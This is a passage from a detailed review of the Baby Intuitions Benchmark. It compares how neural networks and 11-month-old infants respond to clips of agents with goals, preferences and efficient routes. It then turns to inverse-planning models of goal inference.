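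It isn't obvious that "red" is the better assumption, either. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* points out that when adults see someone reach, they infer that she wants to act on the object, but when they see someone walk, they infer that she wants to arrive at a place. Somebody who walks to the same street corner every morning probably wants to be at the corner, whatever is parked there. Woodward's infants watched a hand reach, while the benchmark's shapes travel across a grid, and Gandhi and colleagues themselves ask whether travel draws people's attention towards places.

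The two endings differ most when the circle turns. The networks that predict the agent's moves represent each move as a horizontal and a vertical shift, both scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and the error is the average of the two squared differences. If a network predicts a full move up and left and the circle moves up and right, the error is (2² + 0²)/2 = 2, out of a possible 4. Later moves mostly continue in the same direction and are easier to predict. Since the surprise score is the largest error in the clip, the network's prediction of which way the circle will turn will often determine the score.

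### What the training clips teach

The 28,000 background episodes come in four sets. Each contains some of what the tests require, but in a different arrangement.

| Training set | Episodes | What happens | Difference from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 10,000 | An agent travels to the only object, which may be anywhere on the grid | The tests have two objects, or walls that change |
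| Preference without navigation | 10,000 | Two objects lie right beside the agent, in varied places, and it keeps choosing the same one | In the tests the agent has to travel to its choice |
| Several agents | 4,000 | One object lies close by, and a second agent replaces the first partway through | The tests have two objects, and the newcomer appears only at the end |
| Blocked agent | 4,000 | A barrier shuts in the agent, which uses a key to get out | In the tests the barrier shuts in the object |

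A learner that combined the first two sets would have what it needs for the preference task. It could learn from the first set how agents travel, and from the second that they keep going to the same object when its position changes.

However, a learner can predict most of these clips without combining anything. Gandhi and colleagues note in an appendix that only the preference set requires a model to use the familiarization trials. The other 18,000 episodes each have one goal object, so the rule "the agent goes to the object" is sufficient. Agents never choose between a near object and a distant one in any of the four sets, so a network could learn to predict a move to the nearest object and training would hardly ever penalise it.

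### Three networks and their scores

Gandhi and colleagues trained three main baselines, all modelled on ToMnet. Each condenses the familiarization trials into a character embedding and combines it with the current frame of the test clip to predict what comes next.

Two of the three baselines learn by behavioural cloning. BC-MLP takes 30 randomly chosen moments from the opening clips (100 at test), encodes each frame together with the move that followed it, and averages the results, so it ignores the order of events. BC-RNN uses a recurrent network to read the moments of each clip in sequence. The third baseline, Video-RNN, also reads the clips in sequence but predicts the next frame, pixel by pixel. Video-RNN gets only the frames. The two cloning networks have an advantage over it because they also train on the agent's change of position, which identifies which shape is the agent.

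The team trained the networks on 80% of the background episodes and used the rest to check that they had learned the training tasks, which by this measure they had. Then came the test episodes. The scores are pairwise accuracies in per cent, so chance is 50:

| Task | Video-RNN | BC-RNN | BC-MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 47.6 | 48.3 | 26.3 |
| Multi-agent | 50.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| Inaccessible goal | 74.0 | 81.6 | 76.9 |
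| Efficiency: old detour repeated | 99.2 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Efficiency: detour of equal duration | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Efficiency: formerly inefficient agent | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Instrumental: harmless barrier | 77.0 | 78.2 | 55.2 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 62.9 | 56.8 | 47.1 |

The networks predict efficient paths very well. The 10,000 single-object clips show agents taking the shortest open route, and the networks generalise this to new arrangements of walls. They could do this without linking the route to the individual agent's goal, and the third efficiency test suggests that the two recurrent networks don't make that link. Their errors were about the same whether the agent taking the detour had been efficient or inefficient before, as one would expect if they predict the shortest route for every agent.

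BC-MLP did better there, at 73.8%. It may have learned something about the inefficient agent's character. But that agent takes a curved path with no wall in the way in both the opening clips and the test clip, so a network that copies familiar moves in familiar-looking frames would also predict the test clip better.

### The closer object

The two recurrent networks score at chance on the preference task. Gandhi and colleagues found that in about 70% of trials the networks predicted a move to the closer object. The designers had made sure that the preferred object was not consistently the nearer or the farther one, so predicting the closer object gives a score close to 50%.

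The designers found this striking because the networks had done well on the training clips that involve a preference. They suggest that the longer test trials may explain it. The training clips were short and showed the agent already beside both objects, and a recurrent network may have trouble extracting a preference from longer sequences. Stojnić and colleagues retrained the networks, with five runs of each, and found that BC-RNN did worse than BC-MLP by an order of magnitude on that same training set. So BC-RNN may not have learned much about preferences during training.

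BC-MLP scored 26.3% because it predicted as if the agent preferred a place, so it did learn something from the opening clips. Its design may have encouraged this, because it averages frames and moves, ignoring their order. When every journey starts from the same square, an average easily preserves a pattern like "mostly moves up and left."

The networks' low scores on the multi-agent task are harder to attribute to the familiarization clips, because the objects appear all over the grid in those clips, which separates each object from its location. The scores still lie between 48% and 50%. A score near 50% could mean that a network assigns the first agent's preference to everyone, but Gandhi and colleagues report that the networks again tended to predict a move to the closer object, whichever agent was moving.

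The better scores on the inaccessible-goal task don't require a notion of preference either. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the video network may have learned only that walls block objects and that agents go to objects. By a rough calculation, such a network would score 75%, and the networks scored 74.0%, 76.9% and 81.6%. When walls enclose one object, it correctly predicts a move to the other. When both objects are open, it guesses wrong in half of the pairs, which makes its error larger on the unexpected clip and earns credit for those pairs, or 50%. In the other half it guesses right, so both errors are small and it has an even chance of credit, which adds 25%. The actual explanation must be more complicated, because the video network often predicted that the agent would go to the walled-in object.

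In the instrumental task, the networks predicted that the agent would go straight to the object. That is correct when there is no barrier, and they scored almost 99% or better. When a barrier blocks the object, the agent has to get the key first, and the scores fell to between 47% and 63%. The averages over the three instrumental tests (67% to 80%) don't show this drop.

In tests reported in their appendices, Gandhi and colleagues gave the video network objects and agents that had not appeared in training. It scored 47.4% on preference and 98.5% on the repeated detour, almost the same as before. When they trained the network on scenes rendered in three dimensions, its score on the repeated detour dropped to 66.3%, so its success on efficient movement depended a good deal on the flat view from above. A fourth baseline, trained by offline reinforcement learning, scored 45.7% on preference.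 Its training included a reward based on the agent's distance from its goal, which infants don't get.

### Eleven-month-olds on the same clips

Stojnić and colleagues tested infants at home over Zoom. Caretakers kept their eyes closed, and the experimenter who recorded where the infant was looking did not know which clip was playing. Twenty-six infants took part in the first experiment, and 24 completed each of its two tasks. The infants looked longer when the agent went to the other object (p = .040) and when a formerly efficient agent took a detour (p = .016).

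For the second result, the paper reports an F statistic of 2.60, which would give a p-value of about .12. A t statistic of 2.60 would give .016, so this is probably a reporting error. The design was also flawed because the team had not yet matched the lengths of the two test clips. Detours take longer, so infants could watch the detour clip for longer.

The second experiment corrected this and balanced the side on which the preferred object appeared. The team registered its plan in advance and collected 288 sessions from 58 infants, 32 of whom completed all six tasks. (There are six because the efficiency task became two, one with an efficient agent and one with an inefficient agent.)

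| Task | Infants | Ending labelled unexpected | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed (preference) | 48 | Agent goes to the other object | .049 |
| Multi-agent | 49 | Old agent, not a newcomer, goes to the other object | .071, in the wrong direction |
| Inaccessible goal | 47 | Agent goes to the other object though its favourite is in reach | .891 |
| Efficient agent | 47 | Agent takes a detour | .008 |
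| Inefficient agent | 49 | Agent takes another detour | .119 |
| Instrumental action | 48 | Agent fetches a key it doesn't need | .853 |

Infants reliably showed the predicted effect on only two of the six tasks, the same two as in the first experiment. Across all six tasks together, they did not look significantly longer at the unexpected endings (p = .133).

The goal result is less firm than the efficiency result and, taken alone, is rather weak. Its p-value is .049, while a strict correction for multiple comparisons across six tests would require a value below about .008. But the team predicted the effect, decades of similar studies supported that prediction, and the team had already found the effect once. The earlier studies are themselves disputed. Yuen and Hamlin write in *Exploring 3- and 11-month-olds' understanding of social versus nonsocial goals* that failed replications have raised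 questions about how strong infants' capacity for goal attribution is.

### Why infants may have failed four tasks

Stojnić and colleagues offer an explanation for each null result. In the multi-agent task, the newcomer appears for the first time in only one of the two test clips. Infants may have just looked at the new shape, and the direction of the result fits this. Earlier studies that found agent-specific preferences showed the newcomer in both clips. The explanation seems convincing, and it means this pair of clips doesn't test infants properly.

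In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls change between the opening clips and the test, so infants may have taken the new layout for a different place and not carried the agent's goal over to it. Infants had also never handled things like the key and lock, whereas in earlier studies they either already knew the tool, such as a cloth with a toy on it, or got to try it first.

In an earlier draft of the paper, Stojnić and colleagues analyzed the key task further by separating the 21 infants whose looking had dropped by half during the eight opening clips from the 27 whose looking had not. The first group looked longer at the needless trip to the key (7.14 seconds) than at the direct path (5.25 seconds), as the designers would predict. The second group looked longer at the direct path (10.00 seconds) than at the needless trip (8.83 seconds). Perhaps eight clips were too few for some infants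 to take in a complicated scene. However, the team thought of this split after seeing the data, so the difference is weak evidence and would need to be tested in another experiment.

The inefficient-agent task matters most for the comparison with networks. Results from earlier studies had differed depending on how the obstacles changed. Infants looked somewhat longer at the further detour, but not reliably. The team found no significant difference between this task and the efficient-agent task (p = .484). They conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from an agent that has so far acted inefficiently.

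This claim goes beyond the data. The effect was not significant, and failing to find a difference between two tasks does not show that they are alike. In the draft's analysis by order, the 23 infants who saw the efficient agent first looked at the inefficient agent's direct path and detour for nearly equal times, 7.32 and 7.74 seconds. The 22 who saw the inefficient agent first looked for 8.32 and 11.05 seconds. If that difference is real, infants' responses on this task depend on which agent they see first, so there is no single infant result for a model to match.

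The two papers' descriptions of the networks' behaviour here are also hard to reconcile. Gandhi and colleagues say the networks over-generalised efficiency to agents that had been inefficient, while Stojnić and colleagues say the networks expected efficiency only from agents that had been efficient. The tests do differ, since the 2021 test pairs two detours by agents with different pasts, while the infant version pairs a detour with a direct path by the same inefficient agent. Even so, the detour in the infant version should have been more surprising than the direct path for a network that predicts the shortest route for every agent.

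### How closely the networks fit the infants

To compare infants with networks in numbers, Stojnić and colleagues standardised looking times and surprise scores within each task. A value of zero for the unexpected ending means no leaning either way, and a positive value means more surprise at that ending. The distance between a network and the infants is then:

error = √( average over six tasks of (network's value − infants' value)² )

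The errors were 0.297 for the video network, 0.319 for BC-RNN and 0.492 for BC-MLP. The team also calculated the error for an imaginary observer with no expectations, which would score zero on every task. Its error was 0.143, so it fitted the infants better than any of the networks did. Stojnić and colleagues take this as a sign of how little the networks resemble infants, but note that they had not planned the analysis.

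But the comparison reflects the infants at least as much as the network. If the network's values are all zero, the formula gives the typical size of the infants' own values, so the figure of 0.143 means that infants leaned one way or the other by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Average differences are small on this scale because babies get distracted and differ a lot from one another. A network responds far more consistently. Any observer with pronounced expectations will be far from the infants, whether its expectations are right or wrong.

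A network that passed all six tasks as the designers intended, with a value of 0.5 on each, would have an error of at least 0.5 − 0.143 = 0.357, whatever the infants' values on the individual tasks. It would rate as less infant-like than the video network, which is at chance on preferences. So the error can't distinguish a network that lacks infants' expectations from one that has them more strongly.

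It makes more sense to compare whether the same ending produces more surprise in infants and in networks, ignoring by how much. In the draft, Stojnić and colleagues call this the simplest way to evaluate the differences. Infants and networks match on the efficient-agent task but not on the goal-directed task, where the other ending produces more surprise in BC-MLP and the two endings produce almost equal surprise in the recurrent networks.

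### Correct answers and infant-like answers

BIB's designers labeled its clips according to what they thought a sensible observer should expect, based on their reading of the infant literature. No infant had yet seen the clips. In an appendix, Gandhi and colleagues say that some tasks go beyond established findings, and that no metric could put infants' performance at 100% because infant studies compare group averages.

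The infant data show that answering the benchmark correctly and matching infants are different standards. A network that got every pair right would have clear expectations on four tasks where 11-month-olds showed none that the experiment could detect. A network trained to reproduce the infants' looking times would do badly on the benchmark. Neither outcome would be a defect, because the two standards suit different purposes. A builder of household robots presumably wants the correct answers. Testing whether prediction leads a learner to the expectations that infants have requires knowing what those expectations are, and the experiment identified them with any confidence on only two of the six tasks.

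What counts as "infant-like" also depends on how researchers measure infants' expectations. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* describes a version of Woodward's test in which a moving agent disappears under a disc in the middle of the screen and comes out beside one of two objects. The experimenters recorded how long infants looked at each outcome and where they looked before the agent reappeared. The two measures gave different results. A network's prediction error is arguably closer to where infants looked beforehand, since both concern what the observer predicts before the event, but the comparison with BIB uses how long infants looked at the outcome.

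Later entries use different standards. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, report that a video transformer matches infants more closely in numbers but still makes qualitative errors. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead aims for the correct answers, using a model with built-in assumptions about agents.

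### What the networks' failure is evidence of

Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks "failed to capture infants' knowledge". That is fair for these three networks, but it rests mainly on the goal-directed task, the only one where infants showed a reliable expectation that the networks clearly did not share. The evidence about the networks is solid, since it comes from 1,000 pairs and the retrained networks showed the same pattern. The evidence about infants consists of two modest effects on these clips, plus the older studies of reaching.

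The paper also calls the networks state-of-the-art, but that description needs some caution, because they follow a design from 2018 and were small when Gandhi and colleagues trained them. The video network works on frames of 64 by 64 pixels and summarises an agent in 16 numbers, while the cloning networks use 32. All of them learned only from the benchmark's own clips. The designers say that models may have other training too, since infants come to the laboratory with knowledge of agents, objects and places. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what a large network would learn from years of ordinary video.

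The BIB results don't settle what a small network can learn on a grid. ToMnet had the same basic design as the networks tested on BIB, and it learned to predict which object an agent would seek. Its training mazes had four objects, and its agents regularly walked past near ones to reach a favourite. A network that always predicted a move to the closest object would have been wrong in every such episode. BIB's training clips almost never produce that error. This makes the data a more likely explanation for the BIB networks' failure than the architecture, although the two studies differ in other ways. For example, ToMnet received the maze as separate layers.

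Adding training clips in which agents pass a near object to reach a distant one, while keeping the swapped-object test out of training, would show whether the shortcut came from the training data. If it did, the networks should now predict that the agent will go to the same object in its new location. If they still predicted the nearer object or the old location, the case that prediction alone is not enough would be much stronger. The added clips would make the test easier in one respect, because they would show choosing and travelling together, and the designers separated the two in training to see whether a model could combine them. Infants apparently can, but nobody knows how often an 11-month-old has already watched someone cross a room, past other things, to pick up the one they wanted.

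## A video transformer and a graph network on the same benchmark

The recurrent networks tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark tended to predict that the agent would move to the nearer object, and this guess was hardly ever wrong in their training clips. Two later networks were trained on the same clips, and one of them does much better on the preference task. Whether a network learns the shortcut must therefore depend on its design as well as on the clips.

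### How the video transformer works

*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) uses a transformer, a type of network that compares each piece of its input with the other pieces to find which are related. These comparisons seem well suited to relating an agent to an object, but their number grows quickly with the length of the video. Video transformers usually train on clips of 7 to 10 seconds, while a benchmark episode can last two minutes.

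The model therefore discards most of each opening clip. An encoder shrinks each frame to a grid of 21 by 21 patches, and the model keeps only the three that changed most since the previous frame. Little moves in these clips apart from the agent and sometimes the green barrier, so the three patches mostly follow the agent. This step uses no labels, but it treats whatever moves as important, so it would follow a rolling ball as readily as an agent.

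Attention, as the comparing operation is called, then happens in three stages. The model relates the patches from each familiarization trial to the first frame of the test clip and averages the results over the trials. It relates the parts of that average to one another. Finally, it works through the test clip step by step, again using the three most changed patches of each frame. At every step it produces two predictions, one of the next frame and one of the agent's next position, as a map of 21 by 21 squares. The training loss adds the two errors:

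loss = weighted cross-entropy(predicted map, agent's true position) + *c* × mean squared error(predicted frame, true frame)

The constant *c* keeps the two terms at a similar size. The weighting in the first term compensates for the agent's small size, since a model could otherwise do quite well by predicting "no agent" in all 441 squares. Hein and Diepold added the frame prediction because transformers may not learn to tell agents apart unless training rewards it, and found that it helped on tasks like preference.

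The position target gives the model the agent's location at every step of training, although nothing in a frame marks one shape as the agent. The surprise score also comes from the map alone, so a badly drawn wall doesn't raise it. The video network of Gandhi and colleagues had neither advantage. The position target may not add much on this benchmark, where almost nothing else moves, but the scores are not evidence of what a model would learn about agents from video alone.

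### Scores, and the errors behind them

Hein and Diepold trained the model five times from different random starting points, with almost identical results. With the mean error over a clip as the surprise score, the model scored 82.1% on preference, 49.1% on multi-agent, 89.8% on inaccessible goal, 98.3% on efficient agent, 29.5% on inefficient agent and 92.6% on instrumental action. The model has 772,162 adjustable parameters, fewer than the two behavioural-cloning networks, which have over 900,000 each, so size doesn't explain the improvement.

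The preference score is the most important of these. BC-MLP, trained on the same clips, predicted that the agent would return to the same place, whereas the video transformer usually predicts that it will go to the same object in its new place. The transformer also predicts efficient movement, so it agrees with the 11-month-olds on both tasks where Stojnić and colleagues found a reliable expectation in infants. No other neural network with published scores on the benchmark agrees with the infants on both.

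To find out what the preference prediction depends on, Hein and Diepold gave the models a single familiarization trial and removed one patch at a time. The models tended to rely on the agent's first or last step. In 52.6% of cases, the patch with the largest effect came from the last two frames. Relying on the last step makes sense because the agent is then touching its chosen object. It is harder to see how the first step helps, because it only shows a direction and the objects have since changed places.

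Using one familiarization trial instead of eight made almost no difference to the score. So the model probably doesn't build up evidence of a preference, unlike ToMnet, whose predictions improved with more episodes. It may just find the object that the agent last touched. On the preference task this works as well as attributing a lasting goal, and the benchmark has no trials in which an agent chooses one object seven times and the other once.

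On the multi-agent task, the model seems to confuse one agent with another. When a new agent appeared in the test clip, the predicted frame showed the familiar agent in 27.9% of cases. The model's score is consistent with expecting any agent to want the first agent's favourite, which would produce a score of about 50%.

The score on the inaccessible-goal task is above the roughly 75% that a network could reach by learning only that walls block objects, but the model's predictions are still quite uncertain. Hein and Diepold measured their entropy, which is higher the more a prediction is spread over different squares. For the last frame, it was 0.58 in the single-object training clips, 1.10 when walls enclosed the favourite object, and 1.47 when the agent ignored a favourite object within reach. By that frame the agent is already close to the other object, so the 1.47 may reflect a conflict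 between the agent's past choices and its current path.

The model's errors on the two clips in the inefficient-agent task are almost the same size, so its 29.5% score does not show a strong expectation in the wrong direction. Pairwise accuracy counts even a slight difference as a full failure. The model's lower layers respond differently to an efficient and an inefficient past, but this difference almost disappears in the higher layers, and the model then predicts that both agents will take the short route. Its error is slightly larger for the formerly inefficient agent, probably because no such agent appeared in training. Hein and Diepold point out that expecting every agent to act efficiently is closer to what infants did than the labelled answer is. However, the infant result on this task was not statistically significant, so it supports that comparison only weakly.

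The score is most misleading on the instrumental action task. The model got 92.6%, but its predicted frames usually show the key vanishing at the agent's first step, before the agent has collected it. In 47% of cases the model at least partly predicts that the agent's first step will land on the key, even though the key is usually far away. The green barrier also often disappears towards the end of the predicted clip, although nobody has used the key. The model learned when things disappear in a typical clip, but not what makes them disappear. All three errors probably come from the training clips, where the key is always right beside the agent and the barrier has always gone by the time the agent reaches its goal.

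### Reading positions from the layers

Hein and Diepold also looked for information about agents and goals inside the model. They trained linear regressions on the background training clips to recover the current positions of the agent, goal, key and lock from each layer's activity, then tested the regressions on held-out clips of the same kind.

The readouts generally became more accurate in deeper layers. In the stage that processes the familiarization trials, the goal was harder to locate than the agent, key and lock. Readouts from the stage that processes the first frame of the test clip were the most accurate for all four, especially the agent. In the last stage, the readouts located keys and locks much better than agents and goals. Hein and Diepold attribute this to the long stretches in which the agent waits at the lock for the barrier to disappear, when the agent's next position is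 the same as that of the key and lock.

They conclude that the model implicitly keeps track of agents, goals and subgoals, which Bayesian models represent as explicit variables. Tracking the agent is unsurprising, since the model was trained to output the agent's position. The claim about goals is stronger than the evidence. A goal in these clips is a coloured shape at a visible location, and many of the clips contain no other object, so a readout could succeed by finding the object even if the model does not represent it as something the agent wants. A more telling test would use clips with two objects and compare how well the layers encode the one the agent prefers and the one it ignores.

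### IRENE, a network that reads scene graphs

Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, gave their network, IRENE (Intuitive Reasoning Network), graphs instead of images. They made the graphs, three for each second of video, from files supplied with the benchmark's videos that list what is on the grid.

Each entity becomes a node whose features are its type (such as "agent"), position, colour and shape. The links between nodes represent spatial relations. For example, entity *a* is to the right of *b* if *a* has the larger horizontal coordinate, and it is the right-hand neighbour of *b* if it is one grid space to the right in the same row. Other links connect entities that are adjacent or aligned.

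A graph neural network updates the description of each node with information from the nodes linked to it, then averages all the nodes into one vector for the frame. A transformer reads these vectors, together with the agent's moves, and produces one summary for each familiarization trial. The rest is simple:

context = (summary of trial 1 + … + summary of trial 8) / 8

next position of the agent = *g*(context, graph of the current test frame)

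Here *g* is a small neural network. Like the behavioural-cloning networks, IRENE learns by predicting what the agent does next. But its input is much more privileged than the video transformer's, because the type feature identifies the agent in both the training and test clips, and the file separates walls, objects and barriers. A high score would therefore show only that a network can learn about goals when its input specifies what the entities are and which of them acts.

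IRENE scored 48.5% on preference, 74.9% on multi-agent, 85.7% on the test with a formerly inefficient agent (which Bortoletto and colleagues call irrational) and 83.5% on the test with a blocking barrier. One table in the conference version gives 79.4% for multi-agent, but the preprint has 74.9% throughout. All but the preference score were the best by any neural model at the time. The multi-agent and inefficient-agent scores depended on IRENE's transformer, and fell to 49.7% and 52.4% when a recurrent network replaced it. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' suggestion that recurrent networks do poorly at extracting an agent's character from long clips.

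### At chance on preference, but not with several agents

Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that IRENE can "bind preferences to specific agents", but IRENE performs at chance on the preference task, which involves only one agent. It is not obvious how a network could link preferences to particular agents without having any expectation about preferences.

The multi-agent task may give better evidence, because its opening clips separate a favourite object from a favourite place and the preference task's don't. On the preference task, a network that gave the object and the place equal weight might well score 50%.

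IRENE may instead be responding to the new agent rather than to the choice of object. In the preference task, the two test clips show the same agent reaching different objects. In the multi-agent task, they show different agents going to the same destination. IRENE distinguishes the clips only when the agent differs, as expected of a network that detects only whether an agent is familiar.

This would produce a high score only if the error were smaller for the newcomer. That could happen if the network made an average prediction for any agent that didn't match the opening clips, because such a prediction is rarely very wrong. The network would then be right when both agents go to the original agent's less preferred object, where the newcomer's clip counts as expected, and wrong when both go to the favourite, where it counts as unexpected. Equal numbers of the two kinds of pair would bring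 the score back to 50%. Bortoletto and colleagues give one score for the whole task, which doesn't show whether IRENE succeeds on both kinds.

A variant of IRENE makes the second explanation more likely. In their appendix, Bortoletto and colleagues tested a version whose graph linked only neighbouring entities, which left the agent's node unconnected much of the time. This version scored 98.0% on the multi-agent test and 99.4% on the inefficient-agent test, well above the full network. But it scored only 50.0% on the preference test and 31.8% on the basic efficiency test, so its prediction error was usually higher when the agent took the direct path than when it repeated its old detour. A network that predicts routes this badly is unlikely to predict precisely which agent will travel to which object.

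Its two efficiency scores make more sense if the network predicts that agents will repeat their earlier moves. Such a network would fail when a wall disappears and succeed when an agent that always wandered wanders again. The full network can't only be predicting repetition, since it gets 98.1% on the basic efficiency test, but some of its 85.7% with the inefficient agent may come from doing so. Scoring the two kinds of multi-agent pair separately would be an easy test of the claim about preferences. Until someone does that, the 74.9% score shows that IRENE's predictions depend on which agent is acting, but doesn't show that it has learned each agent's preferences.

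### Removing some of the training tasks

Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four background sets. This is the only systematic study of what networks learn from each part of the benchmark's training data. The most informative combinations are these, with pairwise accuracy in per cent:

| Training sets | Preference | Multi-agent | Harmless barrier | Blocking barrier |
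|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 48.5 | 74.9 | 52.4 | 83.5 |
| All except blocked agent | 49.0 | 76.4 | 92.7 | 63.6 |
| Preference, several agents | 47.7 | 80.4 | 90.6 | 58.0 |
| Preference, several agents, blocked agent | 47.0 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 83.5 |
| Several agents, single object | 48.0 | 50.3 | 94.2 | 71.6 |
| Several agents only | 46.5 | 51.5 | 91.7 | 49.8 |
| Preference only | 48.5 | 49.9 | 73.6 | 62.7 |

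No combination raises the preference score above 49.9%, not even training on the preference clips alone. When the agent has to travel, IRENE doesn't apply whatever it learned from seeing the agent repeatedly choose the same nearby object.

The multi-agent score is clearly above chance for only three of the combinations, all of which include both the preference clips and the clips with several agents. This gives some support to the claim that IRENE binds preferences to agents, since it should need both sets to do so. Bortoletto and colleagues instead attribute the result to agents hardly moving in the clips with several agents, so that the network has to learn about movement from the preference clips. But the network learns movement best from the single-object clips, and adding those to the clips with several agents leaves the score near chance, at 50.3%.

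The score also depends heavily on which sets of clips are used. Adding the blocked-agent clips to the other two sets lowers it from 80.4% to 51.4%, and adding the single-object clips as well raises it back to 74.9%. Bortoletto and colleagues say the blocked-agent clips are unrelated to the multi-agent task. That explains why adding them doesn't improve the score, but not why it falls by 29 percentage points.

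The barrier results are much more regular. In all eight combinations that include the blocked-agent clips, where the agent uses a key, IRENE scores between 82% and 85% with a blocking barrier and between 52% and 54% with a harmless one. Without those clips, it always does better with the harmless barrier. Bortoletto and colleagues interpret the full network's success with blocking barriers as a sign that it relies less on simple rules such as "go straight to the object". It seems more likely that the network has exchanged one simple rule for another, and has learned that a green barrier changes what agents do but not that the barrier's position matters. A network that had learned what the key is for would predict a trip to it only if the barrier was in the way, and would pass both tests.

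### Maximum or mean error

The benchmark's designers scored surprise by the largest error in a clip, but Hein and Diepold got higher scores on most tasks with the mean and reported both. The appendix by Bortoletto and colleagues does the same for IRENE, which makes a direct comparison possible:

| Task | Video transformer, maximum | Video transformer, mean | IRENE, maximum | IRENE, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
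| Preference | 80.8 | 82.1 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| Multi-agent | 49.2 | 49.1 | 74.9 | 63.6 |
| Inaccessible goal | 85.5 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| Efficiency: old detour repeated | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| Efficiency: detour of equal duration | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Efficiency: formerly inefficient agent | 34.1 | 29.5 | 85.7 | 81.2 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 97.9 | 98.7 | 78.4 | 83.8 |
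| Instrumental: harmless barrier | 91.9 | 96.9 | 52.4 | 52.4 |
| Instrumental: blocking barrier | 64.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 99.4 |

The main findings on preference and efficient movement are the same whether a clip is scored by its maximum or its mean prediction error. The blocking-barrier test changes most, with both networks scoring 16 to 18 points higher under the mean. The expected clip in that test includes the trip to the key and lock, so it has many turns and pauses. One badly predicted turn is enough to give the clip a high maximum error, while the mean spreads that error over the whole clip. If this explanation is right, the low scores under the maximum partly reflect how much happens in the expected clip.

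IRENE's multi-agent score, by contrast, falls by 11 points when the mean is used, so the network's response to the agent's identity must be concentrated in a few frames. This would fit either an expectation about which way the agent will turn or a brief disturbance when an unfamiliar agent appears.

Bortoletto and colleagues claim the best result on three tasks, but one of those claims also depends on the choice of measure. On inaccessible goals, IRENE leads by 0.3 points with the maximum and trails by 1.5 with the mean. The task has 1,111 test items, so a lead of 0.3 points is about three items. Such gaps look significant because results vary little between repeated training runs, but that variation doesn't reflect the uncertainty from the limited number of test items.

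Measuring the error only where and when the violation happens would avoid this choice. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) did this for videos of impossible physical events, comparing the average error over the whole prediction with the error in the patches where the impossible event was visible. For a video model trained on footage from cameras worn by young children, the two measures led to different results on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%). Sometimes the average hid a correct response to the event, and sometimes it gave the right answer because of errors elsewhere in the scene.

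That figure may overstate the problem for a better model, because it comes from an early stage of training, when the model was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure. Agreement later rose to about 89%. The local measure can also be less favourable, since it lowered a model's accuracy for some physical principles. Still, the method would suit the preference task well, because the violation is easy to locate: it occurs when the agent turns towards one object or the other. The video transformer's score already ignores most of the frame because it uses only the agent's position, but it still includes all the steps before and after the turn.

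### Two different sets of successes

Using the maximum error, the video transformer averages 75.5% across the five tasks and IRENE averages 75.1%. Both networks predict efficient routes almost perfectly and do well when walls enclose an object, but their other abilities are very different. The video transformer does well on preference and harmless barriers but fails when it has to tell agents apart. IRENE responds to differences between agents and to blocking barriers, but has no expectation about which object an agent will choose.

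The video transformer matters more than the graph network to the question of whether prediction leads to infant-like expectations, even though it has fewer of the benchmark's best scores. It learned the goal expectation that the earlier networks lacked from the same clips, and it works from frames instead of a list of entities. This also weakens the argument that the training data were the main reason the earlier networks failed. The data allow the nearest-object shortcut, but whether a network learns it depends on the network's design. The video transformer may still have learned something narrower than goal attribution, since it needs only one view of the agent's last contact and doesn't tie the preference to the agent that showed it.

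IRENE did worse on preference than the video transformer, although it had more information about the scene. So labeling the agent in the input is not enough to produce the expectation. Bortoletto and colleagues report that IRENE's expectations generally align with those of infants on four tasks, but infants showed a reliable expectation on only one of the four, efficient action.

No neural network from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on the benchmark. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) reviews work that uses it and names only the video transformer, IRENE and the model from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*. That last model has assumptions about agents built in and scores over 99% on both the preference and multi-agent tasks. Some of the benchmark's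 designers have moved on to a broader set of tests in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* (Li, Yasuda and colleagues, 2024), which added tasks about agents and objects, along with a self-supervised model (one that learns without labels). According to Treger and Ullman, that work again found neural networks limited at goal attribution. The best neural results on the original benchmark thus still come from small networks trained only on its own clips.

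## Models with rational planning built in, and the AGENT benchmark

The networks trained on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark had to learn all their expectations about agents from clips. Other researchers build in the central expectation, that agents take efficient routes to their goals. Their models then infer an agent's goal from its movements. These models do far better than the networks on infant-style tests, but they start with much of what the tests are meant to detect.

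### Inverse planning

Inverse planning works backwards from an agent's route to the goal that would make that route rational. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this to vision. Many scenes could produce the same image, and many goals could produce the same route, so in both cases the observer needs strong assumptions to infer which one did. The paper's model is a mathematical version of Gergely and Csibra's account of infants, so it leaves out the agent's beliefs.

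The model needs a rule for how likely an agent is to take each step, given its goal. A rule that allowed only perfect steps would fail the first time an agent stumbled. Most researchers therefore use a noisily rational policy:

probability of a step, given a goal ∝ exp(−*β* × cost of reaching the goal by way of that step)

The number *β* controls how efficient the agent is. Suppose an agent can step only left or right, and a step away from its goal adds two steps to its path, one out and one back. With *β* = 0, it steps at random. With *β* = 0.69, it steps towards the goal 80% of the time, and with *β* = 2, it does so 98% of the time.

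Bayes' rule then turns the observed steps into beliefs about the goal:

odds of goal A against goal B after a step = odds before it × (probability of the step under A / probability of the step under B)

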